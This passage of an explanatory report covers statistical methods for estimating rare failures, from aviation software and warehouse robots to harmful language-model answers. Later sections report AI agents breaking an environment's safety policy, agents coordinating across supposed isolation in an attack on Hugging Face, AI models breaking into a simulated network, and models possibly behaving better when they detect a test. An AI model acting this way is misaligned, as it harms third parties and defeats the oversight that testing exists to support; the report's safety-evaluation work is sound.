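Her method compares a riskier hypothesis, that the model gives a harmful answer with probability p, with a safer one, that it does so with probability p/2. The probability that n answers are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ under the riskier hypothesis and (1 − p/2)ⁿ under the safer one. If all n are harmless, the odds in favor of the safer hypothesis should be multiplied by the second probability divided by the first.

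The following factors are for 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test called AdvBench.

| Harm rates compared | No harmful answer | One harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 14 times towards the safer | 6.8 times towards the safer |
| 0.5% or 0.25% | 3.7 times towards the safer | 1.8 times towards the safer |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 1.3 times towards the safer | 1.5 times towards the riskier |
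| 0.01% or 0.005% | 1.03 times towards the safer | 1.9 times towards the riskier |

A set of runs without a failure is strong evidence that a common harm is absent, but very weak evidence that a harm occurring once in 10,000 answers is.

Kaur also concludes that at a rate of 1%, finding no harmful answers in 520 provides 1.4 times as much evidence as finding exactly one, on a logarithmic scale. The figure is correct, but both results favour the safer hypothesis, because the riskier one predicts about five harmful answers. Finding none outweighs opposing evidence from finding one only when p is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

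The factor needed depends on how bad each error would be and on what the tester believed beforehand. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely. The runs without a failure must then shift the odds by a factor of 100. According to Kaur, this takes 915 prompts if p is 1%, about 9,200 if it is 0.1% and about 92,000 if it is 0.01%.

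### Testing the impossibility result

Kaur then proves that below a certain harm rate p, no feasible failure-free test can supply the required evidence. With at most 100,000 independent trials, a failure-free result can't shift the odds by a factor of two if p is below about 0.0014%. The proof is sound, so its practical relevance depends on its assumptions.

Even if the safer hypothesis describes a model that never does harm, instead of one that does half as much, the boundary only falls to 0.0007%.

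The limit of 100,000 trials matters more, because it depends on the time and resources each trial takes. Zhu and Chang ran their millions of episodes in about three hours on one personal computer. With ten million trials, the boundary would be a hundred times lower. For physical robots, or for answers that an expert has to read, even 100,000 trials may be impractical.

When test results are not independent, the zero-failure bound is usually too low. Test authors write many prompts as variations on one template, and a model that refuses one variation will tend to refuse the others. If each template has 25 variations and the correlation between their results is 0.1, Kaur's correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 150 independent ones. The bound then rises from 0.6% to about 2%. A single pass through the prompts also misses harmful answers that appear only after thousands of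 samples.

The most limiting assumption is that every trial produces harm at the same low rate p. A skilled attacker adapts each prompt to the previous answer and can make harm much more likely. In an illustration by Kaur, a whole campaign of such prompts succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. One unsuccessful campaign shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine, and two independent ones shift them by a factor of 81.

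Such figures are hard to establish. To measure the 90%, testers need a model they know can produce the harm, and the result may not apply to a model that detects the test and behaves better during it. Measuring the 10% is even harder, because testers need a model they know is acceptable.

Kaur says that her boundary would move if someone showed that the effort an adaptive search requires grows more slowly than 1/p as the harm becomes rarer. For some simulated machines, estimators already avoid 1/p growth by provoking the failure and then correcting the estimate to account for this. Her theorem therefore rules out using a set of ordinary runs without a failure to certify that a harm is very rare, but not other kinds of test.

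### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers software whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹. At ten inputs a second, a mission has 360,000 inputs, so the failure probability per input must be at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

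A system that only just met this requirement would run for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would take 114 years to accumulate that many hours. By the rule of three, they would have to run about three times as long without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement.

Butler and Finelli also examine whether developers could repair faults as they find them and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, 23 repairs would be enough, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd fault.

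They find one exception, for systems that receive few inputs and run quickly in tests. Testing a system that receives one input a day would take about 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. The exception doesn't cover flight control, which processes at least ten inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of evidence, including models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. Combining this evidence supports a stronger claim than testing alone, but they found that even the stronger claim falls short of the highest requirements. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest".

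*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level. But the standard also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the calculation for driverless cars. US drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years. If the fleet had driven only 100 million miles without a death, we could conclude with the same confidence only that its rate was below about three per 100 million miles,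 nearly three times the human figure.

### What earlier evidence adds

These calculations treat the test as the only evidence. A Bayesian analysis combines the test results with what people believed beforehand, and can support a much stronger conclusion from the same runs. In Kaur's example, if the assessor already considered the safer hypothesis 100 times as likely as the riskier one, the costs would justify releasing the model without any test.

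A tester who starts by treating every collision rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible barely improves on the zero-failure bound. After 1,000 clean runs, she would be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.299%. She would also see only a 50% chance that the next 1,000 runs will all be clean.

Suppose instead that an engineer knows the robot's design well and is 99% sure that its collision rate is at most one in 100,000. Before any test, a cautious assessor still has to allow for an average collision rate of about 1%, because there is a 1% chance that the engineer is wrong, and in that case the robot might collide every time.

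The 1,000 clean runs remove most of that concern, because a robot with a high collision rate would almost certainly have collided during them. Even if the assessor spreads the remaining doubt in the least favourable way, the average rate is at most about 1.4 in 100,000, roughly 200 times lower than the zero-failure bound for the same runs.

Expert judgement of this kind is hard to avoid. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that most claims about reliability are uncertain, so assessors should formally state their confidence in each one.

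But almost all of the improvement comes from the engineer's 99%, which the runs can barely test. The warehouse robot's true collision rate is one in 10,000, ten times the engineer's limit, yet it would complete the 1,000 runs without a collision nine times in ten.

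## Can a rare failure be measured without waiting for it to occur?

A tester can often measure a rare failure with far fewer runs than it would take to see it by chance. Importance sampling makes the failure common, then gives each occurrence a small weight to correct for this. Multilevel splitting starts new runs from points where earlier runs came close to failing. In ideal conditions, a few thousand such runs of the warehouse robot can replace several hundred thousand ordinary ones. But either method can give an estimate that looks precise but is wrong if it misses one of the ways the robot fails.

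### Making collisions common

In importance sampling, the tester draws runs from an altered distribution q, in which failures are common, instead of the true distribution p. She then weights each failure by the ratio of its two probabilities:

estimated failure probability = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the ith run, and h is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average as long as every failure that can occur under p can also occur under q.

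The warehouse robot collides with probability 0.0001. If the altered distribution makes it collide half the time, each collision has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. A tester who sees 490 collisions in 1,000 draws would estimate a collision rate of 490 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.000098, with a relative error of about 3%. With 1,000 ordinary runs, the relative error would be about 316%, and reducing it to 3% would take ten million runs.

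This example is circular, because the tester needed the collision rate to calculate the weight. Importance sampling is useful when she knows the probability of each random draw in a run but can find out which draws lead to a collision only by simulating them.

Suppose the robot misjudges distances by a random error that follows a known bell curve, and it collides whenever the error exceeds 3.72 standard deviations. The tester doesn't know this limit, but a few trial runs show her roughly where collisions begin. She moves the centre of the curve there, so that about half the simulated errors cause a collision. She then weights each collision by the original curve's height at that error divided by the shifted curve's height. With 1,000 runs, the estimated collision probability has a relative error of about 6.5%. The error would be about 3% if every collision had the same weight, but it is larger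 because the weights vary.

### When the altered distribution misses a failure

Suppose the robot can collide in two ways, each with a probability of 0.00005. Either the camera misses the obstacle or the brakes respond late. The tester knows only about the camera. Her altered distribution produces camera collisions half the time, but brake collisions with a probability of only 0.00001, a fifth of their true rate.

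A camera collision then has a weight of 0.0001, and a brake collision has a weight of 5. In 99% of studies with 1,000 runs, no brake collision occurs, and the tester reports a rate of about 0.00005 with an apparent relative error of 3%, although the true rate is twice as high. In nearly all the other studies, one brake collision occurs and makes the estimate about 50 times too high. The estimates still average to the true rate over all possible studies, but this is of little help to a tester who does only one study.

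Testers often look for dominant weights with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², calculated here over the failures. It is about 500 when the study contains only camera collisions, which looks excellent, but falls to about 1 if a brake collision occurs. Testers therefore get a warning only in the 1% of studies that contain a brake collision.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. If a share r of the altered runs fail, the relative variance of the estimate is

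(1/n) [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

The first term is large when failures are still scarce. In the second term, χ² measures how much the mix of failures in the altered runs differs from the true mix. With r = 0.5 and the right mix, 1,000 runs give a relative error of 3%, as in the first example. In the example with two kinds of collision, χ² is about 12,500 and the relative error is 500%, which is worse than plain sampling. The ideal altered distribution would make every possible failure more probable by the same factor, but the tester would need to know the failure probability to construct it.

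Long runs make the weights harder to control because the weight of a text is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If an altered language model gives each of 100 tokens a probability 5% lower than the original model does, the text has a weight of about 170.

### Reaching the collision in stages

In multilevel splitting, the tester divides the path to failure into stages, each fairly likely once the previous one is reached, and multiplies their probabilities. This doesn't need an altered distribution. Suppose the robot comes within 50 cm of the obstacle in a tenth of encounters, within 20 cm in a tenth of those, and within 5 cm in a tenth of those, and a tenth of these last encounters end in a collision. The probability of a collision is then 1 in 10,000 per encounter.

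1. The tester does 1,000 runs. About 100 come within 50 cm, and she saves the state of the simulation at the moment each one does.
2. She starts 1,000 new runs from the saved states, about ten from each, and counts those that come within 20 cm.
3. She repeats this from 20 cm and then from 5 cm.
4. She multiplies the four observed shares. If they are 0.104, 0.097, 0.101 and 0.095, the estimated collision rate is 0.000097.

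If all the runs are independent, each share has a relative error of about 9.5%. The squares of the relative errors add up, so the product of the four shares has a relative error of about √4 × 9.5%, or 19%. This takes 4,000 runs, while plain sampling would take about 278,000 for the same relative error.

The restarted runs need new random draws. If the tester restores the state of the random number generator along with everything else, all ten copies will do the same thing.

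For a given number of stages, the error is smallest when all stages have the same probability, as Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) note in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithms in an Idealized Case*. The tester rarely knows which boundaries will make the probabilities equal, so adaptive splitting sets them during the study. It repeatedly discards the runs that stayed furthest from failure and replaces them with new runs that start from the level the discarded ones reached. If it maintains n runs and replaces one at a time, the relative error in the ideal case is about √(ln(1/p)/n). For the robot and n = 1,000, this is 9.6% after about 10,000 runs in total, while plain sampling would need about 1.1 million runs for the same error.

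These figures assume that every replacement is an independent draw from all the runs that reach that level. Bréhier and colleagues describe this ideal case as the best performance the method could reach. In practice, several copies share one history, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

### When closeness is a poor guide

Splitting also depends on a good measure of closeness to failure. Suppose the robot often passes near obstacles slowly and safely, and collides only when the camera misses the obstacle altogether, which happens with probability 0.0001. Every collision passes through 50, 20 and 5 cm, but distance no longer shows which runs are in danger. In about nine in ten studies, the camera misses no obstacle in the first 1,000 runs. If the camera has already seen the obstacle in every saved run, copying those runs can't produce a collision.

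The estimate remains right on average, but the later stages add almost nothing except computing time. If the camera's confidence falls gradually before it misses an obstacle, the tester should split on confidence instead. If the miss comes without warning, there are no intermediate stages to split on, and she would do better to use importance sampling to make misses more common in the simulation.

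### Driving policies

In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) applied adaptive splitting to OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system. They ran its software in a driving simulator with a model of normal highway traffic based on recordings of human drivers.

One splitting method works on whole traffic scenarios, so it doesn't have to save a run partway through. It simulates a set of scenarios and scores each one for danger, for example by the shortest time to a collision. It then discards the safest and replaces them with copies of more dangerous ones. It changes the copies at random so that they differ, and uses an acceptance rule to keep them consistent with the traffic model. It repeats these steps until the scenarios reach the chosen level of danger.

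Norden and colleagues estimated one failure per 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods would need. The estimate depends on their traffic model and applies to the software of that time, running without the human driver who is supposed to supervise it. They made the software run deterministically, so the variation came from the traffic. If a controller chooses at random, a tester could treat its random draws as part of the scenario and vary them in the same way.

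### Finding a failure and estimating its probability

Many testing tools search for any situation in which the controller fails. A search might find that the warehouse robot hits a pallet wrapped in reflective film when two lamps flicker at once. An engineer can use this to fix the fault, but the search doesn't measure how often the combination occurs, which might be every week or once in a thousand years.

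Norden and colleagues object that such searches often return exotic cases which don't help developers decide what to fix first. A risk estimate has to cover all the likely failures and weight them by how often they occur. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because it may have tested the wrong cases.

The same runs can sometimes both estimate the failure rate and provide failures to study. Splitting produces a collection of failures, and Norden and colleagues trained a second model on theirs to generate more examples for investigation. But if a search steers towards failures without tracking the probabilities, testers can't calculate a failure rate from the number it finds.

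### Harmful answers that appear once in thousands

The same problem arises with language models that usually refuse a harmful request but occasionally comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at a temperature of 1. Another language model judged which answers were harmful.

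| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The greedy test shows no difference between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but they are ten percentage points apart after 10,000 answers.

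The last column is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly called one harmless answer in 10,000 harmful, about 63% of requests would appear to have at least one harmful answer even if the model never gave any. For Olmo-3-7B, the judge's false alarm rate can't be much higher than 2 in 100,000, since 82% of requests had no answers judged harmful, but the rate could be higher for the other models. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible.

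They then used importance sampling to estimate the probability of harm for each request. They drew answers from an altered version of each model that was more likely to give harmful ones, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary answers would include no harmful one about 95% of the time.

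At such low probabilities, ordinary samples provide only a weak check on the estimates. One harmful answer in 10,000 gives a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from about 0.00025% to 0.056%, which is compatible with very different estimates. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful, which favours requests whose harm rate the ordinary samples overestimated by chance. For example, a request with a true rate of one in 100,000 enters the comparison only if the ordinary estimate is at least ten times too high. The agreement is much stronger evidence for probabilities above about one in 1,000.

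The method also requires access to the model's internal parameters, so an outside tester can't use it on a model she can only query over the internet.

### Small changes in wording

Angell and colleagues next had another language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. Many rewordings changed the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For example, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷. For one rewording, it was 0.19, about 200,000 times higher.

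The size of that ratio is uncertain, because the original estimate is far too low to check with 10,000 answers and the rewording had the highest estimate of 25. But the 0.19 is easy to check, since it means about one answer in five is harmful. When Angell and colleagues sampled ordinary answers to the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful answers appeared sooner.

A precise estimate of the failure rate for one wording of a request is a poor guide to the risk when users make the same request in their own words.

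### Estimators for still rarer events

An altered model has to make a harmful answer common, but if that answer has a probability of one in a billion, the model's designer may have no example to work from. Yang and colleagues start from the original model and revise the altered version in rounds, guided by a related sign that is easier to measure. For instance, if the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data, the sign could be whether it issues the delete command at all. When a few weights begin to dominate, the method also limits how far the altered model departs from the original.

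They tested the method on more than 300 events in the output of two small language models, with reference probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. For the events they could verify best, with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training of the altered model. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the reference on average. That is rough, but 128 plain samples would almost always give an estimate of zero.

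The result depends on the guide. If the guide gives low scores to some of the ways the event can happen, the altered model may rarely produce them, and Yang and colleagues say their limit on the weights can't recover what the guide leaves out.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the altered model by applying a form of splitting to unfinished texts. Suppose the original model has started 1,000 texts, each with a weight of 0.001, and 10 of them look as if they might become toxic. The method copies those 10 until there are 500 and thins out the other 990 to 500. The 500 copies keep the total weight of the original 10, which is 0.01, so each now has a weight of 0.00002. The model then continues all 1,000 texts, and the method repeats the regrouping several times. The estimate is the total weight of the texts that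 are toxic at the end.

In one test, a small model wrote stories from a fixed opening, and the reference probability of a toxic story was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The best version of the method, which grouped unfinished stories first by the model's internal state and later by their toxicity score, was 2.16 times as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by toxicity score throughout was only 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling, because an early fragment rarely shows how the story will turn out. Random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient.

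Liu and colleagues also ran Angell and colleagues' method on this task. They don't report its efficiency, but the spread of its estimates implies that it was about 0.6 times as efficient as plain sampling. A 10- to 20-fold gain on one set of tasks may therefore disappear on another, although in this case a rival team chose the method's settings.

The weighted texts also remain usable if the definition of harm changes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for another story and reused the old samples, the versions that combined internal states with the toxicity score gave estimates within about 2% of the new reference. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 58% too low, because its altered model had concentrated on the stories that counted as toxic under the old definition.

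*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates the probability that a random prompt makes a particular token receive the highest score, which is between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. The model always chooses its highest-scoring token, so only the prompt varies. The paper applies a form of splitting to the model's internal response to the prompt, which changes more smoothly than the text. This method needs a fitted model of how those responses vary, and any mismatch between the fitted model and the actual responses can bias the estimate.

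When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, splitting did better than an earlier method on models with one and four layers and almost tied with it on a two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because it tends to estimate too high. A company deciding whether to release a dangerous model might prefer high estimates, but they would waste effort if the company used them to choose which faults to investigate.

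### Forecasting the worst of many requests

Users will send far more requests than a tester can examine. The risk to the public depends partly on the few requests most likely to cause harm, and the test set may not include them.

Angell and colleagues forecast risk without extrapolating beyond the risks they had observed. If a share F of requests has a harm probability no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. If one request in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new requests will is 63%. They estimated F from 30% of their reworded requests and accurately predicted the risk among the other 70%. But they divided the rewordings at random, so many requests had versions in both groups, and the result is only weak evidence that the method would work for requests on new subjects.

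Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate to risks higher than any in the test. They start with the probability p that a query produces the harmful behaviour and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. Extreme-value theory describes how the largest values in a sample behave, and for many distributions it predicts that the share of values above a high level falls exponentially as the level rises. Jones and colleagues assume that this holds for the scores. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then for high scores

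ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. They estimate a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test.

Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. At that score S = 1/n, so

−ln n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

The published formula has −b where this has +b, apparently a sign error. The forecast probability is then exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor, where p is the harm probability of the worst query. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has a harm probability above 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.001. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.89, so the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to have a harm probability of about 2%.

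The forecast is sensitive to the highest values. If the second probability had been 0.002 instead of 0.001, the forecast would have been about 6%, and with 0.0005 it would have been about 0.6%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but ten points are still few.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on queries that asked Claude models for harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72%.

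The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, which seems large when 72% of the forecasts were within one. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Forecasts that are usually close but occasionally this wrong are a weak basis for releasing a model.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

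Queries less risky than the worst one also add to the total risk. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk from 1,000 test queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

Their forecasts can also guide a search for failures. They used the forecasts to predict whether a fixed budget would produce a more dangerous query if spent on a cheap model that writes many queries or on an expensive one that writes fewer. The predictions were right 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the results differed by more than a factor of 100. Always choosing the option that was more often better would have been right 54% of the time.

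All these forecasts assume that users' queries resemble the test queries. They also extrapolate by at most a factor of 1,000, much less than is needed to get from a test set to the billions of queries that a popular model receives.

### Checking an estimate without brute force

Nobody can confirm a probability estimate of 10⁻⁹ with ordinary runs of a large model, so testers first try the method on events whose probability they can establish in another way. Yang and colleagues built their test events for this purpose. Good results on such events show that the calculation works, but a complicated failure by an agent may happen in many more ways that the method could miss.

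The reference value has its own margin of error. Liu and colleagues estimated theirs for the toxic stories from 1,048,576 ordinary samples, which must have contained about 13 toxic ones, so the 95% interval is roughly 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000. The best version of their method had an average estimate within 4.2% of the reference value, but that closeness is partly luck because the reference value is so uncertain.

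Repeating the whole estimate with new seeds shows how much it varies. Liu and colleagues did this 40 times, and the estimates from their best version had a standard deviation of about 1.6 times their average. Repetition doesn't reveal an error that nearly all the repeats share. In the example with the robot's camera and brakes, 99% of studies would give an estimate of half the true rate.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a small story-writing model produces text that is unusually hard to read. They combine samples from several distributions that favour such text to different degrees, and calculate the margin of error with the bootstrap, which draws many new sets at random from the recorded samples, repeats the calculation on each and measures the spread of the results. Where ordinary samples are sufficient, they use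 Wilson intervals. Because the bootstrap only redraws recorded samples, it can't account for a kind of failure that appears in none of them.

In importance sampling, the tester can also check that the weights of all runs, including those that don't fail, average about 1. If the average is clearly different, that suggests a mistake in the probabilities or an altered distribution that covers too little of normal behaviour. But if the altered distribution leaves out the brake collisions, the true average changes by only 0.00005, too little to notice.

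A better test for missed failures is to estimate the same probability in two ways that are unlikely to miss the same failures, such as importance sampling with an altered camera and splitting on the robot's speed near the obstacle. If the estimates differ by more than their margins of error, at least one is wrong. An estimate of exactly zero should count as a failure of the method, not as evidence of safety. Common scoring formulas take the logarithm or reciprocal of the estimate, which is undefined at zero, so Parulekar and Liu propose one that gives a zero a large but finite penalty.

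Ordinary runs can still expose a serious underestimate. If the estimated collision rate is one in a million, the probability of three or more collisions in the first 100,000 encounters is only about 1 in 6,500, so the tester should reject the estimate if that happens. Exposing an overestimate takes much longer. Even if the robot never collided, the tester would need about three million encounters, by the rule of three, to conclude that the rate is below one in a million.

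For language models, Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the harm probability of real queries after release. If the highest values rise faster than the forecast, the developer can act before a harmful answer appears.

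## When do test runs misrepresent the system in use?

Test runs misrepresent a controller when the situations, version, settings or scoring differ from those in use, when the runs influence one another, or when the controller or an attacker can tell a test from real use. A confidence interval applies only to the failure rate under the tested conditions. More runs narrow the interval but don't move it towards the failure rate in use.

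### A hazard that is ten times as common in use

Suppose the warehouse robot collides only on wet floors, where it hits the obstacle in 10% of encounters. If 0.1% of test encounters happen on wet floors, the collision rate in the test is 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. In the real warehouses, 1% of encounters happen on wet floors, so the rate is 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. A fleet that meets 5,000 obstacles a day would average five collisions a day, instead of the one every two days expected from the test.

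The real rate is 10 collisions per 10,000 encounters, but a million test runs with 100 collisions would give a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.2 per 10,000. With 100 million runs and the same proportion of collisions, the interval would shrink to about 0.98 to 1.02, which still excludes the real rate.

The tenfold increase applies only to failures on wet floors. If half of the test collisions had happened on dry floors, the real rate would be about 5.5 times the test rate.

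### Testing each situation separately

Stratification corrects for a wrong mix of situations in the test runs by measuring the failure rate in each situation and weighting it by how often that situation occurs in use. If situation j has frequency w_j in use and failure rate p_j, the overall failure rate is Σ w_j p_j.

Suppose the tester does 1,000 runs on wet floors and 1,000 on dry ones. She sees about 100 collisions on wet floors, a rate of 10% ± 1.9 percentage points. Wet floors make up only 1% of encounters, so they add 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate, with a margin of 0.02 points. She sees no collisions on dry floors, but the zero-failure bound there is 0.3%, and dry floors make up 99% of encounters. Most of her remaining uncertainty therefore comes from dry floors, and she should do most of her further runs there even though the robot seems safer on them.

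The weights have to come from records of use. If 200 of 20,000 logged encounters happened on a wet floor, the tester knows the frequency of wet-floor encounters to within about 0.14 percentage points.

Finer divisions reduce precision. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, notes that splitting a fixed number of runs among more situations leaves fewer for each. For example, 1,000 runs without a failure, spread evenly over 20 situations, give an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate in any one of them. For all 20 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each must rise to 11.3%.

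Stratification also doesn't help with situations that nobody listed, but the tester can at least check what share of logged encounters fits none of her categories.

### Comparing the simulator with the field

A simulator can have the right mix of situations and still model each one inaccurately. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. Two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or anyone responding to the intrusion. AISI had also switched off one of the Windows protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A deputy technical chief at the UK's National Cyber Security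 Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

The starting state alone can change the measured violation rate. In *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), one software agent worked on a task and a second then took over its files. The second agent broke the test environment's safety policy in 11.5% of these live handovers, about 11.9% of runs that started from a saved copy of the first agent's files, and 17.8% of runs that started with a clean set of files.

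The tester can check a simulator against field data, starting with common outcomes. If the simulated robot waits in 30% of encounters and the real one waits in 36% of 1,000 encounters, the gap is more than four standard errors. She should find the cause before she trusts the simulated collision rate.

Agreement on common outcomes is weaker evidence, because the simulator could model waiting accurately but not braking on a wet floor. Collisions are too rare to compare, so it helps to compare quantities they depend on, such as stopping distance on a wet floor, since every braking test done there provides a measurement.

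### Retesting after an update

A model rented from a provider can change while its name stays the same. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

The obvious check is to repeat the test after each update, but two samples from an unchanged model also differ. Kaplan therefore starts with what he calls a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to see how large a difference chance produces.

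Changing a controller's settings can make test runs unrepresentative, just as changing its version can. Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice of which a varying share was subtly harmful. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the model's answers showed no detectable effect until the harmful share rose above three-quarters. With reasoning switched off, the same trained model's answers got steadily worse as the share grew. If an operator tests a controller with reasoning on and then turns it off to save money, the tests no longer cover the controller in use. Kaplan induced these changes deliberately in small models, so his results don't show how often ordinary updates have such effects.

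A full retest is expensive, and Zhao and colleagues ask how much of it existing logs can replace when an operator changes only part of an agent. Their main case is a gate, a rule that blocks an action if a monitoring model scores it as too risky. They replay each logged run under the new rule until the point where the rule would first have acted differently:

- If that never happens, the recorded outcome stands.
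- If the gate would have ended the run, the operator declares in advance how to count a stopped run. The log must show whether any harm came before the stop.
- If the gate would have refused the action and let the agent try again, the log can't show what the agent would have done. The tester restores a saved state and runs only the remainder, or allows for the best and worst possible outcomes.

They tried this on two gates that let the agent retry, using one log of 7,200 runs. The declared rule approved a gate only if at most 25% of runs caused harm and at least 37% succeeded at the task.

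| Share of runs with harm | Range from the log alone | Estimate with partial reruns | Live result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
| Gate 2 | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

The log alone was not enough to decide whether to approve either gate. With the partial reruns, the rule rejected gate 1 and approved gate 2, as it did on the live results. The reruns took 15% as many agent calls as Zhao and colleagues used to test both gates live.

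The method assumes that everything else, including the model, tools and users, stays the same, and that the agent does not anticipate the change. It also assumes that a restored run behaves like a live one. The sampling guarantees require independent runs. The experiments used models from a single family, and none of the agents was trying to evade oversight.

Replacing the model itself defeated the approach. The new model reproduced none of 99 logged runs, so the old log settled nothing about it.

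### When runs influence one another

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a large failure of independence among agents. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared software store. About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

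The 1,200 agents are those that used the message board, not a random sample of those launched, so the 58% that joined such attacks is a misleading estimate for agents in general. Many joined after reading messages from others, so a margin of 3 points, which treats the agents as independent runs, is also wrong. Of 30 agents that METR, which evaluates AI models, picked at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

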